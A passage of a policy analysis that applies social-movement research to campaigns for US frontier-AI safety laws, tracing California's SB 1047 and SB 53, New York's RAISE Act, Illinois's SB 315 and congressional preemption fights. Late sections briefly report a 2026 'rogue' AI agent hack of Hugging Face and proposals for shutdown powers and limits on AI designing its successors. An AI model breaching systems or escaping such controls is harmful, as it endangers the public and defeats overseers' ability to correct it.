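Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, tested these ideas on anti-nuclear movements active in 18 industrial democracies before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. For each country, he calculated the share of intended reactors that the industry failed to build or had to close, excluding closures for purely technical or economic reasons. This is a better measure than nuclear power's share of electricity, which was higher in Switzerland (37 percent) than in Canada (12 percent) even though the Swiss movement was far more successful. Kolb scored each country's openness on six features, including federalism, referendums and the strength of judicial review.

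Across all 18 countries, Kolb found no significant correlation between openness and the anti-nuclear movement's success. A correlation appeared when he removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where protesters were trying to prevent the introduction of nuclear power rather than end it. He argues that a government that has spent little on nuclear power can drop its plans to avoid a fight, however closed its procedures are. Once it has reactors, it will defend them, and protesters have to rely on obstruction.

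In both sets of countries, success was most closely correlated with conflict among political leaders, and had no significant correlation with the strength of the movement. Eighteen countries is a small sample, and some of the possible causes overlap, since leaders' disagreements probably influence public opinion. Still, a large campaign is unlikely to achieve much when political leaders are united.

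Austria is an exception to the rule that sunk costs protect a project. Its institutions were fairly closed, and it had finished building the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in 1978, but voters rejected the plant in a referendum that year and it never started. A single way for outsiders to influence a project may be enough if it lets them make the final decision.

### Quiet politics

Outsiders may stay away even when a procedure is public. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can cause layoffs and break agreements between workers and managers, but the public rarely paid attention to the rules. Parties and legislatures largely stayed away too, so organised managers got to make the rules. Culpepper attributes the managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference,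 rather than campaign donations.

*Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the final chapter of Culpepper's book, reduces its argument to the claim that business power falls as public attention rises. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, gives the example of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Conflicts of interest at accounting firms were a boring technical matter until the scandal drew public attention to them, and business then lost much of its ability to shape the outcome. If Culpepper is right, campaigns should have more success with the parts of a law that get front-page coverage than with its definitions and thresholds.

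The Swiss inheritance tax is a counter-example, because business won a noisy public vote on it. Unity helped the companies get their version of the issue into the press. But Swiss business was also united on executive pay and immigration and lost those votes, so unity does not guarantee a win when the public is watching. Culpepper cites research which found that powerful Danish unions also benefit from quiet politics. It seems to favour any well-organised insider, and a professional body with a permanent seat on a committee might prefer little press coverage.

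A fair test of this theory would measure attention before the decision, for instance by counting news stories about the particular clause. Otherwise, it is easy to misuse the theory by calling an issue noisy because business lost.

### Who wins when private bodies write standards

Technical standards are written with little public attention. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied the international bodies that write product and accounting standards, partly by surveying companies. They found that a company needed more than money and technical skill to influence a standard. It also had to hear about a proposal early, while the text could still change, and to have a national organisation that could present a single position on behalf of its country.

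European countries typically have one main standards organisation each, while the United States has many competing ones. American companies therefore tended to learn about international product standards later, and had less influence over them than their size would suggest. The pattern reversed in accounting, where the United States had a single recognised standard-setter. National wealth cannot fully explain these results, since the United States did well in one field and badly in the other.

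By this reasoning, a campaign group that first sees a standard when the public consultation opens will change little of substance. European standards committees' secrecy rules make early information harder to get. ISO 26000, an international standard on social responsibility published in 2010, is a partial counter-example, because unions, consumer groups and other non-governmental organisations took part in the drafting alongside industry. But it only offers guidance, and organisations cannot be certified against it.

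### Pressing a company directly

Campaigners can also press a company directly to change its behavior, without asking the state to pass or enforce a law. Baron calls this private politics. He thinks the most vulnerable companies sell to consumers who can easily switch, cause some visible harm, and operate in several countries, so that activists in one can protest about what the company does in another. A firm that makes machine tools for other businesses is less vulnerable.

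In 1995, Shell's British company planned to sink Brent Spar, a disused oil-storage platform, in the deep sea. Fourteen Greenpeace activists occupied the platform, accompanied by nine journalists. German drivers began to boycott Shell, and its sales there fell by 20 to 30 percent, and by up to 40 percent in some areas. Shell Germany suggested that the project could be halted, but Shell UK kept towing the platform to the dump site before giving in that June. Shell Germany was losing the sales while Shell UK made the decision. This split slowed the response, but it also gave Greenpeace allies inside the company, where worker representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board had already objected to the plan.

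A consumer brand can also withstand a boycott. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson demanded that the brewer Anheuser-Busch place 15 percent of its purchases, bank deposits and wholesale business with black-owned firms, and threatened to boycott its beer. Customers could easily have changed brands, but the company could point to a workforce that was 18 percent minority, and it had built good relations with black leaders in its home city, St. Louis. Its chairman refused to meet Jackson until September 1983, after which Jackson withdrew his criticism.

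Baron suspects that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that worked. To avoid relying on famous cases, King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, collected American boycotts from 1990 to 2005. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that about 25 percent of the 133 boycotts, which targeted 177 companies, won a concession. The companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.5 percent after the announcement and, if the boycott lasted, by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. All the boycotts had appeared in at least one of five major newspapers, so the success rate for boycotts in general is probably lower.

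King found that large companies were more exposed and that spare resources helped protect a company's share price. Highly admired companies suffered little at first but attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as companies without a reputation ranking. His earlier study, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), found that companies were more likely to concede under heavy media attention, especially if their reputation had already declined.

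A company under attack can also try to improve its image without changing the practice. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, looked at 221 boycotts and found that companies publicised more of their good works after a boycott began, and more still when the boycott got more coverage. A gift to charity or a new ethics programme may therefore be a response to pressure without being a concession. King told Northwestern University that some companies might do better to wait than to respond, because the public moves quickly from one controversy to the next.

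These studies might suggest that companies without worried customers or shareholders are safe from outside pressure. German drug companies were in roughly that position in the 1980s, when activists campaigned against genetic engineering. Weber, Rao and Thomas studied six of them in *From Streets to Suites* (2009), using 295 newspaper articles, company documents and 18 interviews. Medical professionals distributed most of the products, so consumers had little to boycott. The main shareholders fought off activists' resolutions, and company scientists and executives did not take up the cause. The law that followed permitted many of the practices the activists opposed.

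Even so, the campaign affected some of the companies. It weakened the managers who favoured biotechnology, divided company leaders and made investment look riskier. Hoechst left a $37 million plant in Frankfurt idle, and both Hoechst and Bayer moved some work abroad. Three of the six companies succeeded with the technology despite the campaign. Weber and colleagues attribute the variation partly to how each company made investment decisions. With only six companies, ordinary business reasons may have mattered more than they allow, though they did find that early entry into the field did not explain success. The activists' win was limited, since moving work abroad does not stop the research.

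### Deadlines, lawsuits and the threat of removal

Timing can give outsiders influence they would not otherwise have. In the summer of 2000, Greenpeace launched a boycott of Coca-Cola over a greenhouse gas in the company's drinks machines. The Sydney Olympics, which Coca-Cola sponsored, were about to begin. Coca-Cola promised to stop using the gas in refrigeration by the 2004 Olympics.

A company that needs official approval is similarly vulnerable. In 1985 the Green Party joined the government of the German state of Hesse, and its environment minister, Joschka Fischer, blocked Hoechst's permits for biotechnology plants. A later government restored them. Elsewhere, activists delayed plants by filing objections and suing over procedure. This approach will probably lead to delays or conditions more often than a permanent ban. Kitschelt notes that no appeals court in the United States or West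 Germany had permanently revoked a licence to build or run a nuclear plant.

Kolb, drawing on Gerald Rosenberg's work on American courts, observes that judges lack the means to carry out major reforms and depend on politicians to do it. This limit mattered less to the anti-nuclear movement because it wanted to stop construction. By the same logic, a group can more easily get a court to halt a product than to set up an inspection system.

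There is only weak evidence that the threat of removal makes decision-makers more responsive, though in theory it should. Kolb found no significant correlation between unstable voting patterns and anti-nuclear success, perhaps because the voters were changing parties over other issues. Company managers may also respond to a vote they have won easily. A shareholder resolution asking BP to phase out oil and gas production got only 7 percent of the vote but attracted a lot of publicity. In November 2002 BP left the group lobbying to open an Alaskan wildlife refuge to drilling. The resolution may have contributed, though environmental groups had also been criticising BP over the refuge in other ways. Outside shareholders have less leverage where founders keep control through dual-class shares, which give them extra votes.

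### Questions to ask of any venue

A campaign choosing among venues can ask the same questions of each. The last column gives a result that would count against the prediction.

| Question | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the companies that the rule would bind agree with each other? | A united industry will block or weaken the rule; an early defector makes it more likely to pass | A united industry loses, or a split one still gets its way |
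| Does the venue depend on these particular companies? | It will avoid binding duties on companies it cannot replace | A government imposes strict duties on companies whose investment it badly needs |
| How many veto points are there? | Where there are many, campaigns will block more than they create | A contested new rule gets through a venue with many veto points |
| Has anyone already spent heavily on what the campaign opposes? | Preventing a project will be easier than reversing it | A company or government abandons a costly project more readily than a mere plan |
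| Do the venue's leaders disagree about the issue? | Pressure will work mainly where they already do | United leaders give way to a large campaign |
| Is the public watching this particular clause? | Companies will do better on obscure details than on headline provisions | Campaigners win the details and lose the headline provisions |
| When did outsiders first see a draft? | Those who arrive at the consultation stage will change little of substance | A late comment changes a central requirement |
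| Can customers leave, and is the company's reputation at risk? | Long media coverage will bring concessions, or publicity about good works instead | Companies concede as often without coverage as with it |
| Does the target need an approval or face a deadline? | Concessions will come before the date and may weaken afterwards | The date makes no difference to what the company offers |
| Can anyone remove or sue the decision-maker over this issue? | A decision-maker safe from both will offer meetings and statements more than binding commitments | A founder with full control accepts binding limits under outside pressure |

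## US state legislatures: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois were the first American states to pass laws aimed at frontier developers. Campaign groups had pressed for such laws, but by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also supported them, so it is hard to tell whose influence prevailed. California's case is the best documented, because legislative staff there publish a detailed analysis of each major version of a bill.

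### How a bill moves, and where outsiders come in

A state bill begins when a legislator agrees to introduce it. It then goes to one or more committees that deal with its subject, and usually to another that looks at its cost. Committees hear witnesses and can amend the bill or block it. If they approve it, the full chamber votes, and then the other chamber repeats these steps. The first chamber must agree to any changes the second makes before the bill goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. California's governor had 30 days to decide at the end of the 2026 session, and any bill he ignored would have become law without his signature, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

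Outside groups can take part at every step, by proposing the bill, testifying, asking for amendments, lobbying the governor and writing letters that committee staff summarise. In California they can also be a bill's official sponsors, which means that they proposed the bill or helped to develop it. The legislator who introduces the bill, called the sponsor elsewhere, is called the author in California. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) names three sponsors for SB 53: Encode, the AI-policy nonprofit Secure AI Project and the advocacy group Economic Security California Action. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored a 2026 law that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

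Sponsorship is better evidence of influence than an endorsement, because a sponsor is often involved before the bill is written. It is much weaker evidence of influence over the final law, as SB 53 shows.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required developers to have a safety plan, protection against cyberattacks and the ability to shut the whole system down before training such a model. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to hire an outside auditor. A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the definition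 of a covered model.

Nobel laureates, Hollywood actors and some AI developers backed the bill, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed it, as did trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress and several of the largest developers. They argued that its liability rules would ruin small companies. Some also said developers could go to jail if others misused their products, a claim Transformer calls misleading. Other critics worried that the bill's computing threshold would go out of date, catching routine models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

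The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized it for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and for resting on too little evidence about where AI was heading.

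These reasons cannot fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, regardless of where people use them. By then, a report from experts he had chosen had partly answered his complaint about evidence. But the new bill had also dropped the liability rules, the audits and the ban on risky releases, which the companies had fought hardest. The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025) describes the veto as siding with technology companies that found the requirements too rigid, and his later signing of SB 53 fits that account.

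### From the expert group to SB 53

The experts were led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report covered transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent evaluation. Transformer points out that most of the report's recommendations resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed, although the report hardly discussed legal liability.

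The Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 on 28 May, before the report came out, so that vote is poor evidence of what senators thought of the final law. Wiener then amended the bill to follow the report. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) made it stricter by adding annual outside audits from 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers to law enforcement. Amendments of 5 September removed the audit requirement along with much else, and the Assembly passed the bill a week later. The Senate's analysts recorded the vote that night as 45–7. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

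| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 before the September amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models over 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers over 10^26 operations with $100 million in revenue | Developers over 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Who can change that definition | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
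| Releasing a risky model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must explain its decision | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessments |
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to | Developer must disclose whether it can | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 | None |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Same ban as for release | Published assessments | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
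| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report to state officials | Employees and contractors protected | Employees who work on safety risks protected, but not contractors |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Must check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No duty | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, 30 percent for repeats | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

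Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could have been fined up to $100 million for a first offence. The maximum fine under SB 53 equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of its duties. The offences also differ, because SB 1047's penalties would have applied to actual harm or imminent danger, while a company can violate SB 53 by failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework.

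The September amendments also narrowed the definition of incidents a company must report. In the July text, theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counted as an incident in itself. As signed, the law counts it only if someone dies or is injured. The amendments also removed property damage from the clause on loss of control. Under the narrower definition, OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates want a lower threshold to cover more incidents of that kind.

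However, one late change in the September text broadened the definition of catastrophic risk, lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

More than 50 organisations registered their support for SB 53, including unions, child-safety groups and catastrophic-risk groups. Nine business groups opposed it, either outright or unless it was amended. The committee's staff nevertheless wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill to address the opponents' concerns, and that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. The larger number of supporters evidently did little to protect the bill in its last week. The concessions didn't satisfy the business groups. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology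 trade associations thanked Wiener for the changes, then asked for 60 days in which companies could correct a violation without penalty.

The official lists miss some of the most important lobbying. They include Anthropic as a supporter but do not include Meta, Alphabet or OpenAI as opponents, although all three lobbied against the bill, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Transformer heard that opponents were making their case mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspapers. In a letter on 11 August, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a narrower version of this idea. It lets state officials accept a federal rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least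 as strict. Lehane's letter may have prompted that clause, but the similarity does not prove that it did.

### New York: changes after the vote

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with much larger fines than California's. The bill covered companies based on how much they had spent on computing, regardless of their revenue. It also covered some smaller models trained on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) gives the cost threshold for those models as $5 million.

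RAISE was weakened after the legislature had passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and legislators then negotiated some of their own measures back in, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Such changes are easier in New York because a governor can sign a bill in return for legislators' promise to alter it in a second law, called a chapter amendment. Hochul signed RAISE on those terms on 19 December 2025. The legislature passed the second law on 11 March 2026, and she signed it on 27 March.

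New York's final RAISE Act replaced the computing-cost test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the fines by 90%. The stated reason for the new threshold, quoted in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, was to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so campaigners and companies will be able to press it for stricter or looser requirements without a new bill. It is still small, and got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state opened a portal where developers must register by 1 January 2027, according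 to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### Illinois: the audits survive

Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement that California's legislators had removed. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is following the law and its own safety framework, and must publish a redacted version of the report. The Senate passed the bill 52–5, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

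OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026). A representative of the trade association TechNet objected to the audit requirement, telling a committee that private auditors would be making highly subjective judgements without national standards. The nonprofit Secure AI defended the requirement, and the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, kept it after legislators looked into whether enough firms could do the audits.

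Illinois also amended its bill late, but kept the main requirement that civil-society groups wanted. Legislators clarified who could be an auditor and how to protect confidential information, partly in response to Secure AI and Anthropic. They also postponed most duties from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE as passed | New York RAISE, final | Illinois SB 315 |
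|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | $500 million revenue | $100 million spent on computing | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual outside audits | No | No | No | Yes |
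| Main duties begin | January 2026 | Never in this form | January 2027 | January 2028 |

Accounts differ on whether New York requires any audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) mentions a single New York audit when a company first reaches a certain size, while Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* calls Illinois's audit requirement the first in any state.

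### What the thresholds do

Only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold of 10^26 operations that all three laws share, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The computing threshold will therefore exclude fewer developers, and the revenue threshold will matter more.

The revenue threshold made the laws easier to pass, because opponents could no longer object on behalf of start-ups. But Newsom's experts had advised against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small company, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build a powerful model. The business groups quoted this advice against SB 53. They had a point, because a company with a dangerous model and little revenue has only light duties in California. The argument also served their interests, since their largest members would have to comply.

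### Enforcement and new proposals in 2026

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener said it was too early to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Outsiders will have trouble judging it later too, because the law exempts incident reports from California's public-records act and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting by 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Justice estimated that enforcing the law would require eight more staff and about $2 million a year, which it said it could not cover from its existing budget.

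On 16 November 2026, after an investigation and a subpoena, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. This first big lawsuit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which is older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). The suit asks for civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. OpenAI had already called the breach a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. The case counts as enforcement, but so far it is not evidence that SB 53 can be enforced effectively.

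California's lawsuit against OpenAI is also a counter-example to the idea that governments go easy on companies they depend on. AI brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Bonta sued anyway, perhaps partly because Californians elect him separately from the governor, who has to balance the budget.

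Newsom also changed course. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend new rules, including some that he had vetoed in SB 1047. He also told them to speed up work on two bills he had just signed: SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The recommendations followed on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists mandatory outside testing and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

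The experts also suggest that state officials, rather than the companies, might choose each company's auditor. Rif Saurous of METR had told a Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, who can refuse to work with them again. If that is right, the groups that campaigned for audits will also have to push for a say in who hires the auditors.

In February Wiener had predicted that outside audits might return under California's next governor. They returned to the agenda sooner, under Newsom, who had vetoed them. CalMatters attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm after the summer's AI agent incidents. Campaign groups had kept these ideas under discussion since 2024, so they had proposals ready when the incidents happened, but they can't take sole credit for the change.

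For now the recommendations are only a public statement. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will decide on any that pass next year. State senator Josh Becker has separately announced a bill that would make large developers devote a set share of their research to safety, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. In New York, Hochul has raised the possibility of requiring a shutdown mechanism. Michigan and Massachusetts have bills similar to the three existing laws, according to CSIS.

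### Did the groups win, or did the companies settle?

These laws can be read as a victory for campaign groups over the industry. Encode and its co-sponsors got SB 53 passed despite opposition lobbying by OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet. Their failed 2024 campaign for SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 possible. Newsom set up his expert group because he had vetoed SB 1047, and the group's report became the basis of SB 53.

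The companies may instead have accepted modest rules in exchange for a uniform standard. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, similarly described the new duties as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This argument was a sensible way to win votes, but it also suggests that the law required little of the companies.

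OpenAI's change of position fits this reading. It lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025 but endorsed Illinois's stricter bill in 2026, saying that the three states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework". On the day the Illinois House voted, OpenAI published a governance policy designed to match all three laws. A company that already has to obey two similar laws loses little by accepting a third. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

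The policy researcher Miles Brundage suspected in 2025 that OpenAI mainly wanted fewer bills, rather than uniformity for its own sake. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, found some of SB 53 thoughtful but thought its biggest danger was the precedent it set for states to lead instead of Congress. President Trump did not accept that precedent, and in December 2025 he issued an order against state AI laws.

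The points on which groups and companies disagreed are the best guide to which reading is right. In 2025 they disagreed mainly about liability, audits, contractors, the size of fines and the definition of an incident, and the companies got most of what they wanted on each. New York's 72-hour deadline was a modest exception. Illinois's audits are the groups' best result because they survived TechNet's opposition, but the two developers that had taken a public position supported the bill. So the groups probably deserve much of the credit for there being laws at all, while the companies largely decided how strict they would be.

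California's new proposals will be a harder test of civil-society influence because they go well beyond what developers do voluntarily and would end the rough uniformity of the three laws. If the legislature adopts an emergency shutdown power or limits on AI-designed AI over OpenAI's and Anthropic's objections, that would show that the companies' approval no longer limits what it will pass. If the two companies support those measures, it will be as hard as it was in Illinois to tell who persuaded whom.

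### Signs that a campaign is failing

Some signs of a likely veto appear before a bill reaches the governor. When SB 1047 reached Newsom, several of the largest developers opposed it, and it contained nothing he had asked for. SB 53 was more likely to be signed because it followed a report he had commissioned. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, put SB 53's chances of becoming law that September at about 75 percent. A campaign has a better chance of a signature if it first gets the governor's own advisers to recommend its proposals, though it may have to drop any they leave out.

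Late amendments that weaken a bill are easier to miss, because the bill still passes and its supporters still celebrate. Comparing the final text with the version from two months earlier will usually reveal them. In California, the risk was greatest in the last week before the floor vote, when amendments appeared faster than some groups could respond. In New York, it was greatest in the nine months after the legislature first passed the bill, when campaign staff may already have stopped working on it.

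## The US Congress and the White House

Congress can regulate frontier developers nationwide, and it can override or forbid state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Preemption has been the main fight over AI in Congress since 2025. Campaign groups and their allies have defeated it there twice, but they have not yet persuaded Congress to impose any safety duty on frontier developers.

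### Why Congress is easier to stop than to move

Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one of several steps. A bill normally has to get through committee in each chamber and then win time on the House floor, which the Speaker controls. It needs a majority in the House and, on most subjects, the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

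AI bills have stalled at several stages in Congress. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split the draft into smaller bills. Eleven of these cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That week 107 Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson had just said on television that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

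A bill can also stall after passing one chamber almost unanimously. In September the House voted 417–3 for a bill on who pays for the power-grid upgrades that data centres need, but Senate Democrats blocked it on a 57–43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows a selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted by August 2026. This was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images shared without consent.

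A preemption law has to get past the same veto points, so groups that defend state laws have the easier job in Congress. Their record on preemption is therefore little evidence of whether they could pass a law of their own.

### How the moratorium lost 99–1

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill was moving under reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. More than 140 organisations, including groups of technology workers, teachers and artists, asked House leaders to drop the ban, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. The House passed the bill with the ban in it.

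The Senate's Byrd Rule limits reconciliation bills to budget matters. To satisfy it, Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. Opponents then warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband fund, as well as the $500 million meant for AI. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concludes that Cruz's move backfired. It gave governors and senators from rural states a reason to object that had little to do with AI.

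The two coalitions did not follow party lines. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Unions, religious organisations and children's groups joined them. The moratorium's supporters were large technology companies, their trade associations, venture capitalists, the commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House AI adviser David Sacks. They argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

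Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was decisive. She had opposed the moratorium from the start, but agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws (Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*). Campaign groups immediately attacked the compromise, saying a loophole in it would leave Tennessee without its protections for children and artists. Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. Early on 1 July the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

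The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* identifies four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who had vocally opposed the measure throughout. With the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus, they made 51, just enough to strike it. If Blackburn had kept to the deal and no other Republican had defected, the vote would have been a 50–50 tie and the amendment to strike it would have failed. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes Cruz as saying the compromise would have "passed easily" with her support, and he may have been right. Once she withdrew, senators who might have accepted a moratorium had no reason to vote with the losing side.

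The groups' criticism and Blackburn's reversal came close together, and she said she had found "problems with the language", which fits their complaint. But she also had a state law to protect and a long record on children's safety online. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who had first proposed the moratorium, gave another explanation. He told AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* that conservative hostility to Big Tech had been "the differentiating factor". The campaign probably decided the outcome, but it could do so only because Republicans had already split.

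### Preemption by other routes

Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again by November 2025, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* describes a letter against the plan from more than 250 organisations. The defence bill text released on 7 December left preemption out. Members of both parties had again opposed preemption, and a defence bill usually needs votes from both, so the letter was at most one of several causes.

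Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, and that in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that treats some state AI laws as already preempted.

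None of this repealed a state law, but it may have weakened some. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia passed a House committee unanimously but did not pass the state Senate. In February, the White House had written to the Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The dispute does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. He beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

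### The Obernolte–Trahan draft and the groups' letter

As a compromise with defenders of state AI regulation, the Great American AI Act would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and accept outside audits. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them.

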